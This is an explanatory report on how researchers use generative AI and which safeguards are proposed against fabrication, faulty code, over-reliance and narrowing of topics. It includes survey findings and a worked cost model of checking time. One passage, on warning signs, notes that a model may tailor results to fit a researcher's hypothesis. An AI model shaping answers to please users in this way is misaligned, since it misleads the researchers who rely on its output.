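# Safeguards for using generative AI in scientific research, and whether they preserve its benefits

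## What do researchers use generative AI for, and what can go wrong?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or data on request. Researchers mostly use language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models on large amounts of text, and the models generate answers by predicting what text is likely to come next. Researchers use them to find and summarise papers, edit manuscripts, write code and analyse data, and most users say this makes them more efficient. The models also make mistakes, some hard to spot, and a mistake in a published paper can mislead anyone who later relies on it.

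Journals, universities and researchers have responded with safeguards, which are practices, tools or rules for reducing the risks of using AI in research. Examples include looking up every reference before citing it, a program that tests whether a cited paper exists, and a journal's requirement that authors declare their use of AI. Researchers use AI mainly to save time, but many safeguards take time, and a thorough enough one can use up all the time saved.

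### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one of the likelier tokens to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. During training, developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its probabilities fit real text, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. None of these steps requires the text it produces to be true. Likely text is often true, because accurate statements about well-covered subjects are common in the training text, but it is less reliable on subjects that the training text barely covers. If a researcher asks for papers on an obscure enzyme, the model can produce plausible surnames, a suitable journal and a title with the right words in it, and the citation looks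 the same whether or not the paper exists. Output that presents something non-existent as real is called a fabrication or, in everyday usage, a hallucination. Many current products add retrieval, which means that the model first searches a collection of documents or the web and then answers from what it finds. It still composes the answer token by token, so it can cite a real paper for a claim that the paper does not contain.

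### What researchers use it for

The publisher Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025 and found that 62% used AI for research or publication tasks, up from 45% in 2024. The share who used it for work of any kind was 84%, according to Wiley's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025). Even as use grew, the share who worried about inaccuracies and hallucinations rose from 51% to 64% over the same period.

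Surveys from 2026 show which tasks are most common, but they asked different questions, so their figures do not extend Wiley's series. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (Springer Nature, 2026) reports that nearly half of the 10,480 researchers surveyed in March 2026 often used AI to gather information and to edit. The share was about 48% among people with under three years' experience and about 34% among those with twenty years or more. Oxford University Press surveyed over 2,600 researchers and found a similar order of tasks. In that survey, 55% used AI tools to discover existing research, 46% to summarise it and 45% to edit their own write-ups. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) adds that 35% of respondents in the arts and humanities never used AI in their research, against 15% in science, technology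 and medicine, and that only 20% of all respondents trusted what AI produced. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 scientists for Google and its partners, in which nearly half used some form of AI every day. People interested in AI are probably more likely to answer such surveys, so the true rates of use may be somewhat lower.

Surveys rely on what scientists say they do, but two AI companies have also published studies of what scientists type. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study from OpenAI, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. On average, 28% of a scientist's messages were for reading and learning and 27% were for writing and communication, and 68% of the scientists had sent at least three messages about developing research ideas (智东西,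 *科学家拿AI干什么？*, 2026). Scientists who were still looking for a direction often asked the model to propose one, while those who already had a question usually asked the model to refine or criticise it. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the scientists had also used the tool to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. The sample consists of people who wanted an AI subscription. Software sorted the messages without any human reading them, which protects privacy but rules out a manual check of the categories.

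Researchers' use of AI varies by product. In Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which covers 207,000 research sessions, data analysis was the most common use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that it accounted for 33.7% of sessions in the ordinary Claude application and 48.1% in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, while generating ideas and hypotheses accounted for only 4.2% and 2.1%. These shares of sessions are compatible with OpenAI's 68%, which counts people who had asked for help with ideas a few times. Apparently, many scientists ask for such help occasionally, but few spend much of their AI use on it.

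An AI agent is a language model that carries out a series of steps by itself, using tools such as search, code or laboratory equipment. According to Anthropic, a coding agent such as Claude Code can take a dataset and a question, program the analysis, run it, read the results and revise its approach without a person stepping in. Among social scientists, 39% of economists but only 4% of education researchers used coding agents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more*.

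Little of this activity is visible in the finished papers. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), AI-related publications made up between 5.8% and 8.8% of scientific output in 2025, depending on the field. If a biologist uses a chatbot to tidy an introduction and doesn't mention it, that use isn't counted.

### Four kinds of harm

For *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Potential for Generative AI in their Fields*, Morris (2023) interviewed twenty scientists, all with ties to Google's parent company, within about three months of ChatGPT's release. They were already concerned about unreliable facts, fake data, publication spam and lost opportunities for critical reflection. Different people are in a position to notice different harms, and this affects which safeguards could work.

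The most familiar problems are errors and fabrications that enter a paper, which in principle any reader with the sources can find. An early case was Galactica, a language model that Meta trained on scientific literature and released in November 2022. Morris recounts that Meta withdrew it from public use within days, after it generated false citations and offensive pseudo-scientific abstracts. Models have improved greatly since then, but fabricated references still reach published papers. Omissions can mislead just as badly. A summary may correctly report that a study found increased activity in a brain region but leave out that the researchers used a statistical threshold so lenient that chance alone could have produced the finding.

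Faulty code or data analysis is harder to spot, because the result may be the only false statement in the paper. In brain imaging, for example, a scanner records the brain slice by slice over a second or more, and researchers then correct the data for these delays. If a language model writes the correction script with the slices in the wrong order, the script still runs without an error message and the resulting maps look normal. But the estimates of brain activity are inaccurate, and the error carries through every later step. To find it, someone has to read the code or run it on data for which the right answer is known.

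Over-reliance means accepting AI output that one should have rejected, or delegating so much that one's own understanding or skill suffers. A doctoral student might, for example, give a dataset to a coding agent, get back a clean table of results, and be unable to explain to an examiner why the agent dropped a fifth of the observations. The table may be right, but nobody on the project could have told if it were wrong, and a student who works like this for years may never learn to tell. Checking the paper will not reveal this harm, which can occur even when the paper has no errors.

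Other harms appear only when many researchers' choices add up, so even a careful researcher can't see them alone. The best-studied example is the narrowing of research topics. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) covers 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, dated 1980 to 2025. A classifier trained for the study identified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI methods, based on their titles and abstracts. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading research projects 1.37 years sooner.

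Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with a program that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took random batches of papers and measured the distance from each batch's center to its farthest paper, which they call the knowledge extent. The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and AI papers covered a narrower range in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred sub-fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost nothing to do with where AI use concentrated, but the availability of data seemed to matter a great deal. That would explain how scientists can benefit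 individually while science as a whole loses, since each scientist does well by moving to questions with plenty of data, which leaves fewer people working on questions without it.

People often read too much into these numbers. The 4.63% is a difference between AI papers and other papers, so it does not mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that amount. The study also covers all kinds of AI, and its most common methods include older statistical learning techniques and neural networks that recognise images. Language models appear only in the last few years of the study, and Hao and colleagues call their analysis of that period preliminary. Someone who used a chatbot to write or read, without saying so in the title or abstract, counts as a non-user. The advantage in papers and citations persisted when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but ambitious or well-equipped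 scientists may still be more likely to take up AI, and the team acknowledges that it cannot fully identify a causal link.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested language models more directly, with working scientists as judges, in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They took recent preprints, extracted the research puzzle from each, and had 26 models propose hypotheses without seeing the author's own. They then asked the preprints' authors to rate the proposals, and 6,749 did. Models that answer straight away produced hypotheses that closely resembled one another. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, covered a wider range. Most leading models now reason, so this similarity may be less of a problem than it was. But every model, including the reasoning models, proposed null hypotheses (claims of no effect or no difference)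 less often than humans did. This matters because a literature without null results exaggerates how large and how common effects are.

Bao and colleagues also looked for signs of this in 38.9 million papers from medicine and the social sciences. The share of abstracts without any null claims had been falling for years, but it rose in both fields after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The rise was larger in medicine, where AI use is also higher, and the range of topics in medicine first grew and then contracted. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because it rests largely on timing, and other things changed in the same years. Even if language models are the cause, some of the shift could come from editing, since a model that polishes an abstract may drop the sentence about what the study did not find without the study itself changing. Still, the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues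 surveyed reported a move toward safer questions, which is consistent with these findings.

### Two tests for a safeguard

Finding out whether a safeguard reduces a harm requires comparing work done with it to the same work done without it, through an experiment or an audit that counts errors in real papers. Surveys cannot settle the question, because a researcher may sincerely say that she checks everything and still miss an error. Checking here means comparing AI output with a source, a test or the researcher's own knowledge before using it. It is also necessary to specify the harm, because a tool that catches every fabricated reference does nothing about a wrongly ordered brain scan.

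When the benefit of generative AI is time, it can be measured as net time saved, which is the time AI saves on a task minus the time spent on prompting, checking and repair. If a script takes an hour to write by hand, and using AI takes five minutes of prompting, twenty of checking and ten of repair, the researcher saves 25 minutes. If checking takes fifty minutes instead, she loses five. About 45% of the scientists in OpenAI's survey said that the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited the tool's value, according to 许. Safeguards can also preserve or remove benefits other than time, such as clearer English from authors who grew up with another language. A complete ban on AI, if everyone obeyed it, would prevent the harms but remove all the benefits, while a one-line declaration at the end of a paper would keep nearly all the benefits but might not prevent any errors.

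## Which safeguards do researchers propose?

To reduce the risks of generative AI, researchers mostly propose that a person check its output. The most detailed evidence comes from a survey of 457 software engineering researchers, conducted from June to September 2025 and published as a preprint in April 2026. The respondents had published in the field's leading venues between 2023 and 2025, and 74% used generative AI for research.

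One open question asked respondents how they would mitigate each risk that concerned them. Of the 158 people who answered, 138 proposed at least one safeguard, ten did not know, eight did not use generative AI, and two said nobody could mitigate the risks. One member of the survey team sorted the answers into categories, and three colleagues reviewed the result. Some answers fall into more than one category. Respondents had no list to choose from, so the table shows the share who thought of each safeguard unprompted. Someone who did not mention disclosure, for example, may still favour it.

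| Safeguard | Share of the 138 answers | Example of a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 65.2% | A researcher inspects everything the model produces and has the final word |
| Education | 10.1% | Show researchers what happens when they use AI incorrectly |
| Technical safeguards | 9.4% | Use retrieval, so that the model answers from documents |
| Task limits | 8.0% | Use AI for well-defined tasks such as correcting grammar, and keep it away from work at the edge of existing knowledge |
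| Transparency | 5.9% (disputed) | State in the paper which parts of the research AI supported |
| Governance | 2.9% | Require open data and materials, so that others can repeat the study |

The preprint's text mentions five categories, but its table lists six, and the text describes all six. The table also gives 17 answers for transparency next to a share of 5.9%, although 17 out of 138 is 12.3%. Either the percentage is wrong and transparency ranks second instead of fifth, or the count should be eight. Human oversight leads by a wide margin in both cases, but the order of the other categories means little, since only three answers separate education from task limits.

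### What human oversight involves

Human oversight covers several practices that take very different amounts of time. The most familiar is double-checking. Respondents suggested running a conventional search alongside the AI search, confirming that each citation points to a clear passage in the cited paper, and rereading an edited sentence to make sure its meaning has not changed. One respondent warned that even routine writing help can introduce errors, because a model that drafts an abstract may add things that the paper does not contain.

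Double-checking takes longer for some tasks than for others. An author already knows what her own paragraph should say, so she can approve an edited version in a minute. To check a summary of twenty papers properly, she would have to read the papers, which is much of the work she hoped to avoid.

Other respondents emphasised that the researcher should make the final decision about which of the model's suggestions to use, and answer for the result. This takes almost no time, but researchers will find errors only if they look for them, and they can approve a statistical analysis that they do not understand. Perhaps for this reason, one respondent wanted to restrict AI to people who can already do the task well themselves.

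Researchers can also do the analysis by hand first. One respondent recommended preparing some content, or at least forming an idea of the topic, before consulting the model. Another, describing how he used AI, said he had asked a student to label a dataset and then had ChatGPT label the same data. Comparing the labels revealed overlooked cases and measured how closely the two sets matched. Because the student finished before the model started, the model's labels could not influence the student's. But the student still labelled everything, so the comparison improved the data without saving any time.

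Respondents also wanted peer reviewers to spend more time on each manuscript and read it in more detail. This would be hard to do at scale, and it would shift the work of checking from the author, who saves time by using AI, to a reviewer, who is usually unpaid and gains nothing from the time saved.

### The less common proposals

The respondents who proposed education mostly wanted researchers to understand what can go wrong. One suggested publicising real papers that contain misinformation, falsification or plagiarism as a warning to others.

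Technical safeguards ranged from choosing a more reliable tool to building new ones, such as programs that flag incorrect claims or AI agents that help to verify research. One respondent's method, which needs no new software, is to rephrase the question, ask it in a separate conversation and see whether the answer changes. The reasoning is presumably that a model tends to repeat well-documented facts, while fabricated details often vary between attempts. The method cannot catch an error that the model makes every time.

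Respondents proposed more varied task limits than the example in the table suggests. One would let AI draft part of an introduction, but only as a placeholder that the author replaces before submission. Another was happy for AI to summarise literature but did not want researchers to rely on it to select papers, because researchers come to understand a paper by reading it. This second limit addresses over-reliance, which double-checking may not, because a student could confirm that every sentence of a summary is correct and still not have read the paper.

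The survey team grouped quite different proposals under transparency. Some respondents wanted authors to declare their use of AI, for instance in the limitations section, which helps readers decide what to examine. Others wanted models that researchers can inspect and customise, which would help them when they use the tool. The governance category covered rules and procedures set by institutions, such as guidelines from journals and funders.

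Most of these safeguards still depend on someone checking the AI's output. Researchers learn from training what to check, reviewers learn from a declaration where to look, and when a program flags a doubtful claim, a person usually still has to find out whether the claim is wrong. Task limits are the main exception, because a researcher who selects the papers herself, for example, has no AI selection to check.

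### Do these safeguards keep the benefits?

The 138 answers list what researchers think would make AI safer, but whether its benefits would survive is an open question. The survey team set out to learn how researchers can mitigate risks without missing the opportunities that AI offers, and the preprint describes the answers in those terms. But the question that respondents saw was only about mitigating risks. The team did not ask about or measure the burden a safeguard would place on researchers or how much of the benefit would remain.

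The same survey does show which benefits are at stake. Among respondents who used AI for research, 91% agreed that it helps people who are not native English speakers. Most also agreed that it makes research tools and scripts easier or faster to develop (78%), speeds up manuscript writing (73%) and administrative work (72%), and helps with coding data (70%), meaning assigning labels to material such as interview passages. Only 51% agreed that it helps with brainstorming, and the same share disagreed that it helps generate new hypotheses.

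Human oversight probably reduces some of these benefits more than others. Help with English should remain useful, because an author can usually recognise a good sentence faster than she can write one. But if a researcher uses AI to label thousands of interview passages, checking every label means reading every passage, so she may save very little time. She could check only a sample, but she would then have to accept some errors in the rest.

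Some safeguards conflict with a benefit that respondents reported. One respondent valued AI because it let them use programming languages and methods without being an expert in them. The proposal to restrict AI to people who can already do the task would remove that benefit. But there is a good reason for the restriction, since researchers often need help most in areas where they are least able to check it. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, advises particular scrutiny of confident recommendations in unfamiliar fields, because fluent reasoning can have flaws that are hard to see without expertise.

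*An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academics* recommends that researchers never use AI text in their own work. They may ask for an outline or an example passage, but should then write everything themselves. This keeps the model's sentences out of the paper, though a mistaken idea could still get in. Fluent writers might still save some time on planning, but researchers who use AI because writing in English is slow and difficult for them would lose most of the help.

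Respondents' low trust in the tools explains why so many of them want oversight. Of those who used AI for research, 34% were confident in the tools, 12% considered them reliable for research and 9% felt safe relying on them. Trust varied by task, with 77% trusting AI for writing and dissemination, 41% for analysis and interpretation, and 23% for formulating research goals and questions. An unreliable tool can still be useful if checking its output is quick enough. The 73% who reported faster writing may already have allowed for checking time, but we cannot tell from the survey whether they did.

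The survey team calls this problem a tension between productivity and effort, because responsible use also takes expertise and critical attention. One respondent wrote that sensible use requires effort "that many researchers are not willing or capable of investing". The team advises researchers to budget time for learning the tools and checking quality, but does not estimate how much. It also warns that students who rely on AI too early may never acquire the expertise needed to oversee it, a concern that nine respondents raised without being asked.

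Two of 158 respondents thought that the risks cannot be mitigated, so for them the only safeguard is presumably not to use AI. This count may understate how common the view is, because people who reject AI altogether had little reason to answer a question about making it safer. In the final comments, another respondent called generative AI a non-starter for research unless developers solve the problem of hallucinations.

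### How the question shapes the answer

Only four respondents proposed governance when the team asked how they would mitigate risks. But when the team asked whether the field should regulate the use of generative AI, 101 of the 119 who answered were in favour, nine were against and eight were undecided. (These add up to 118, and the preprint does not explain the missing answer.) The team asked the same group of researchers both questions, so the difference probably comes from the wording. A question about how "you" would reduce a risk invites people to describe their own habits, and few researchers can write a journal's policy.

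The figure of 101 also makes support for regulation look more definite than it was. Only about a quarter of the sample answered the question, and many supporters added conditions. One respondent wanted a table of permitted uses that would forbid AI for peer review, accept it for brainstorming and allow it for labelling data only under specific requirements. Another would accept AI-written code if the authors check it carefully and know they are liable for any mistake they miss. A third, who had reviewed papers that seemed to contain text copied from ChatGPT, supported regulation but did not know how it could work. One opponent argued that nobody had regulated research in the era of Google, so there was no reason to start now.

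A second survey of software engineering researchers is further evidence that the wording of survey questions affects the answers. *Moving Forward with Generative AI in Software Engineering Research* (Condé Araújo, Condé Araújo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 289 people's answers from late 2025 to general questions about their research community, including what they would change. Those who mentioned AI asked for clearer norms on disclosure, shared standards for evaluating studies that use language models, better reproducibility and fairer access to computing power. They did not propose individual checking, the most popular safeguard in the first survey.

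One respondent found it "extremely stressful" to double-check a language model's work when reviewing, and objected that the burden of proof was moving from authors to reviewers. Condé Araújo and colleagues matched each complaint to the proposed changes and found none that addressed the burden on reviewers. They note that the lack of proposals doesn't make the problem less important, and that the community may not have a solution yet. Respondents to the first survey had proposed that reviewers read more carefully, which would, if anything, increase the burden.

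### Other fields

Surveys in other fields have mostly used different questions, so the rankings are not directly comparable. They can still show whether software engineers are unusual in their distrust and their preference for checking.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) in the research process* (Andersen, Degn and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of researchers at Danish universities, conducted in January and February 2024, which received 2,534 responses. *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) across different Research Phases* (Sørensen, Horbach and colleagues, 2024) gives the number invited as 29,498, so under a tenth responded. Respondents rated 32 possible uses of AI on a seven-point scale from problematic to excellent research practice, but were not asked to propose safeguards.

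Most ratings were mildly positive, but every one of the 32 uses received some ratings at each extreme. Respondents generally approved of using AI to edit language and to program an analysis. They were more critical of using it to design experiments, develop theory and review other people's papers, and they disagreed most about synthetic data and about creating or altering images. These researchers were in effect setting task limits, which only 8% of the software engineers had proposed, but people who are asked to judge tasks one by one will sort them into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

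The Danish team also found three groups of respondents with similar opinions. One group approved of using AI for code and statistics but was sceptical about using it for ideas and peer review. Another, which included a disproportionate number of humanities scholars, theoretical natural scientists and qualitative social scientists, accepted it only as a language assistant. The third group, in which junior researchers were well represented, saw AI as a way to accelerate research and approved of nearly everything. A single list of permitted tasks would therefore be too strict for some fields and too lax for others, and Andersen and colleagues recommend guidelines that each discipline helps to write.

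The three groups differed more in their opinions than in how they used AI. According to Sørensen and colleagues, they used it for much the same tasks, though in different amounts. Many respondents commented that researchers should only use AI "critically and reflexively". This resembles the software engineers' call for human oversight but is vaguer about what a researcher should do. The survey is from early 2024, when fewer researchers used AI and the models were much weaker, so some of the ratings have probably changed.

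Checking is at least as popular among eating disorder researchers. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* (Linardon, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 158 of them, 110 of whom used AI for research. Of these users, 62.7% said they always verified the output before using it and another 30% said they often did, but only 31.8% had ever disclosed their use of AI. Respondents chose from fixed options and knew that a journal's executive committee was running the survey, which may have encouraged them to give the responsible answer. Even so, the gap between checking and disclosure fits the software engineers' priorities. But disclosure habits vary a good deal between fields. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026), written for Springer Nature, describes a survey of 1,017 researchers in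 which 70% of those in medicine said they always disclosed AI use, compared with 34% in science and engineering.

*Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 433 people who had published in sociology journals and also found low trust in AI output, regardless of how familiar respondents were with the technology or how often they used it. But more than half of the software engineers felt pressure to learn and use generative AI, while the sociologists generally felt little. Researchers who feel they have to use a tool may prefer safeguards that let them keep using it, which could be one reason why so many software engineers chose oversight and so few chose task limits.

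Education and guidelines rank much higher when a survey offers them as options. In Ithaka S+R's survey from early 2024, 47% of biomedical researchers called uncertainty about best practice for research integrity a major barrier to using AI. In Wiley's 2025 survey, 57% of respondents named a lack of guidelines and training as a main obstacle to using AI more, and 73% wanted publishers to provide clear guidelines, according to Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”*. Elsevier's *Researcher of the future*, also from 2025, found that only 27% of researchers believed they had adequate training in AI and 32% thought their institution governed it well. Wiley and Ithaka S+R asked what keeps people from using AI, not what would make its use safer. Still, the demand is far greater than the 10.1% of software engineers who thought of education would suggest.

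Researchers across these fields tend to distrust AI output, and in surveys that covered checking, most users said they do it. Researchers agree less about which safeguard should come second, after checking.

### Matching the safeguard to the task

The software engineers' six categories sort safeguards by the kind of measure, such as a rule, a course or a program. This helps people decide who has to act, but it gives a researcher little guidance on a particular piece of work. For example, checking a list of references requires different steps from checking a script that processes brain scans.

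*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) offers a different classification, based on the function a researcher hands over to the model. These functions include writing, searching the literature, analysis, interpretation, choosing a method and framing the research question. For each function, the paper gives a typical risk, a suitable form of oversight and a question the researcher should be able to answer about her own work. In literature searches, the typical risk is a fabricated reference, and oversight means checking every citation against its source and consulting the primary evidence where the claim requires it. The classification draws on existing disclosure frameworks and common research tasks, and is not meant to be complete. Its advantage is that it ties each safeguard to a specific harm, so researchers can test whether the safeguard prevents that harm.

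*A practical risk framework for large language model use* also goes through common research tasks and lists warning signs that should lead to immediate checking, however low the risk seems. One is a result that fits the researcher's hypothesis perfectly, because real data are usually messier and the model may be tailoring its answer to her expectations. Others are an unfamiliar citation in her own field, a precise statistic without a clear source, and a confident recommendation on a subject she does not know well.

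Warning signs like these could help researchers spend limited checking time where errors are most likely, but they are more useful to people who know the field well. A professor who has read the main papers will notice a citation she has never seen, while a first-year doctoral student finds most citations unfamiliar and would have to check nearly all of them. Some errors, like the wrongly ordered brain scans, have no warning signs, so every researcher has to set aside time to test code even when nothing seems wrong.

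## How much of the time saved is left after checking?

Testing code that looks fine, or opening a paper to confirm a citation that is probably right, costs time whether or not there is an error to find. Net time saved accounts for this by subtracting prompting, checking and repair. But it leaves out the errors that a researcher misses, which can cost far more time later. A fuller measure includes them:

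Net gain = H − G − C − E·d·R − E·(1 − d)·L

The table explains the symbols and gives values for an invented example, in which a researcher asks a language model to write a script that cleans a dataset.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Time the task takes by hand | 120 minutes |
| G | Time spent prompting | 20 minutes |
| C | Time spent checking | 0, 40 or 90 minutes |
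| E | Expected number of errors in the output | 0.5 |
| d | Share of the errors that checking catches | 0, 0.8 or 1 |
| R | Time to repair an error that she catches | 15 minutes |
| L | Later cost of an error that she misses | 300 minutes |

If a researcher doesn't check an AI-written script at all, she seems to save 100 minutes, because she spends 20 minutes on prompting instead of 120 on writing the script. But there is one error for every two scripts, and each missed error takes up 300 minutes later. That averages 150 minutes per script, so she loses 50 minutes overall. If she checks for 40 minutes and catches 80% of the errors, repairs take 6 minutes on average and missed errors take 30, which leaves a gain of 24 minutes. A 90-minute check catches every error but reduces the gain to 2.5 minutes.

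The 40-minute check is the best of these options. Checking for another 50 minutes would catch the last fifth of the errors but save only 28.5 minutes on average. The longer check is better if a missed error wastes more than 515 minutes, but using AI then saves only 2.5 minutes overall. So where mistakes waste a lot of time, AI may save almost none unless someone finds a faster way to check.

Better models change the result by lowering E. If one script in ten has an error instead of one in two, and a missed error still wastes 300 minutes, it makes sense to skip the check, which saves 70 minutes on average, compared with about 53 for the 40-minute check. If a missed error wastes 3,000 minutes because other teams have built on the result, skipping the check loses 200 minutes on average, the 40-minute check roughly breaks even, and only the 90-minute check saves any time (8.5 minutes). Researchers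 who use a more reliable model can therefore check routine work less, but they still need to check carefully when a missed error would waste a lot of time.

In the formula, E should count only the errors that AI adds, because people also make mistakes when they work by hand. If the researcher's own scripts contain just as many errors, the time later lost to missed errors is no reason to avoid AI. The formula also assumes that she would otherwise have done the task by hand. It measures only time, so it leaves out benefits such as clearer English or a better understanding of the data.

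*How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka, 2026) gives similar advice to laboratories. Current models may waste more time than they save on some tasks, and recognising those tasks takes practice. Ntampaka recommends asking whether AI gives a good return on investment, not just whether it speeds up a single task.

### Who pays for a missed error

The person who misses an error often doesn't pay for it. A colleague may lose the five hours when she reuses the script, or a stranger may lose them trying to repeat the study. If the researcher in the example leaves out the later cost because others will bear it, her results look quite different:

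| Time spent checking | Net gain when all costs count | Net gain for a researcher who bears no later cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | −50 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 24 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

From her point of view, the 40-minute check wastes 46 minutes, although it saves 74 minutes across everyone involved compared with no check. This helps explain why people check too little even when they know that AI makes mistakes, because they spend their own time checking and much of the benefit goes to others.

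In the example, the 40-minute check becomes worthwhile for the researcher herself if she expects to bear only about 38% of the later loss, or 115 of the 300 minutes. Many researchers probably expect to bear at least that much for some errors, since they build their next study on the last one and a retraction can damage a career. But an author bears little of the loss from an error that nobody traces back to her. Authors therefore have the least incentive to check for errors that are hard to find later, such as a mistake in an analysis script that nobody else will run.

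### What scientists report

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists and, unusually, asked about both time saved and time spent checking. Respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week and put most of it back into research. Codreanu told Hall (2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*) that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

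It is not entirely clear whether the seven hours are what remains after checking. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) gives them as the average among researchers who reported net time savings, which suggests that the figure already excludes time spent checking. But the article also says that researchers lose some of their gains to checking, as if the seven hours were measured before it.

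Suppose a scientist saves 7 hours by this measure and spends a quarter of that, or 1.75 hours, on checking. If the 7 hours are the total before checking, she keeps 5.25. If they are what remains after checking, she keeps all 7, and AI saved her 8.75 before checking. She saves a lot of time either way. But 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking, and the published percentages do not show how much more.

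The average saving is probably lower for scientists in general. According to Campus Technology, the survey's average covers only respondents who reported a net saving. Hall adds that the team recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted too many frequent users of AI.

Checking also takes longer in some fields than in others. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, while a biologist may have to make a protein and test it in a living system to check a model's prediction of its function. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that scientists in health and the life sciences spent the highest share of their saved time on validation. Codreanu, whom Gamble interviewed, calls the time spent on validation a "verification tax" and doesn't expect it to disappear as models improve, because replication and expert judgement are central to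 science.

Researchers would spend some of this time even without AI. A biologist has to test a hypothesis in the laboratory whether she or a model thought of it, so the experiment isn't extra work unless the model's suggestions are worse than hers and she runs more failed experiments as a result. Checking that a model's reference exists is always extra work, because a researcher who found the paper herself would already know that it does. The survey's shares may combine both kinds of work, in which case they overstate how much time checking AI adds in experimental fields.

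OpenAI's study of scientists who use ChatGPT produced a more optimistic estimate. Liao and colleagues surveyed 251 of them, who estimated that the same work at the same quality would take 1.9 times as long without AI. This figure is an average across eight kinds of research work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). 智东西 reports that the estimates ranged from 1.35 times for managing research to 2.83 times for developing research software. About 45% of the respondents complained about the time spent checking, which was the difficulty they mentioned most often.

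The two surveys could both be right if scientists use AI for only part of their work. If AI nearly halved the time for everything a scientist does, it would save her about 19 hours in a 40-hour week, rather than seven. But scientists also teach, attend meetings and run experiments, and AI may help little with those. A scientist who works 1.9 times as fast with AI and saves seven hours a week would be using it for tasks that take about 15 hours without it and 8 with it. The samples also differ, since OpenAI's respondents had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then volunteered for a survey about AI.

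Even an accurate estimate of speed can exaggerate the gain. In the invented example, the researcher who checks for 40 minutes spends 66 minutes in total, including repairs, on a task that takes 120 by hand. She could truthfully say that she works 1.8 times as fast, close to the average in OpenAI's survey. But her gain is only 24 minutes after subtracting the harm from errors she missed, which she can't include in her estimate because she doesn't know about them.

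Liao and colleagues also measured how often scientists followed up on an answer. On average, scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after 31.8% of requests, according to EconoTimes. The share was 38% for writing and communication and 34% for research software. Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when the request required more scientific expertise. They may check more carefully where mistakes are harder to see, or the model's first answers may be worse on those requests.

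These follow-ups are a poor measure of checking because they include requests for a friendlier tone and miss checks made outside the conversation, such as comparing an answer with the original papers. OpenAI's data therefore show that scientists often rework what they get, but not how long they spend checking or how many errors they find.

### What trials measure

Both surveys rely on people's estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI, and these estimates can be badly wrong. 许 quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the reported gains because people are poor judges of their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are even worse. The best-known evidence that people misjudge their productivity comes from software development, which is close to the task where OpenAI's respondents reported the largest gains.

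METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer; METR, 2026). On average, the developers' estimates of how AI affected their time were too favourable to AI by 40 percentage points.

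The trial measured how long developers took to complete a task, including any prompting, checking and repair along the way, but not the later effects of errors they missed. Its main lesson for research is that people can lose time with AI while believing they are saving it. The 19% figure is weak evidence about today's tools, because AI has improved a great deal since early 2025 and these developers' years of experience may have made them unusually fast without AI.

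METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, so these results alone can't show that AI saved time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the speedup across the whole sample at 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the context.

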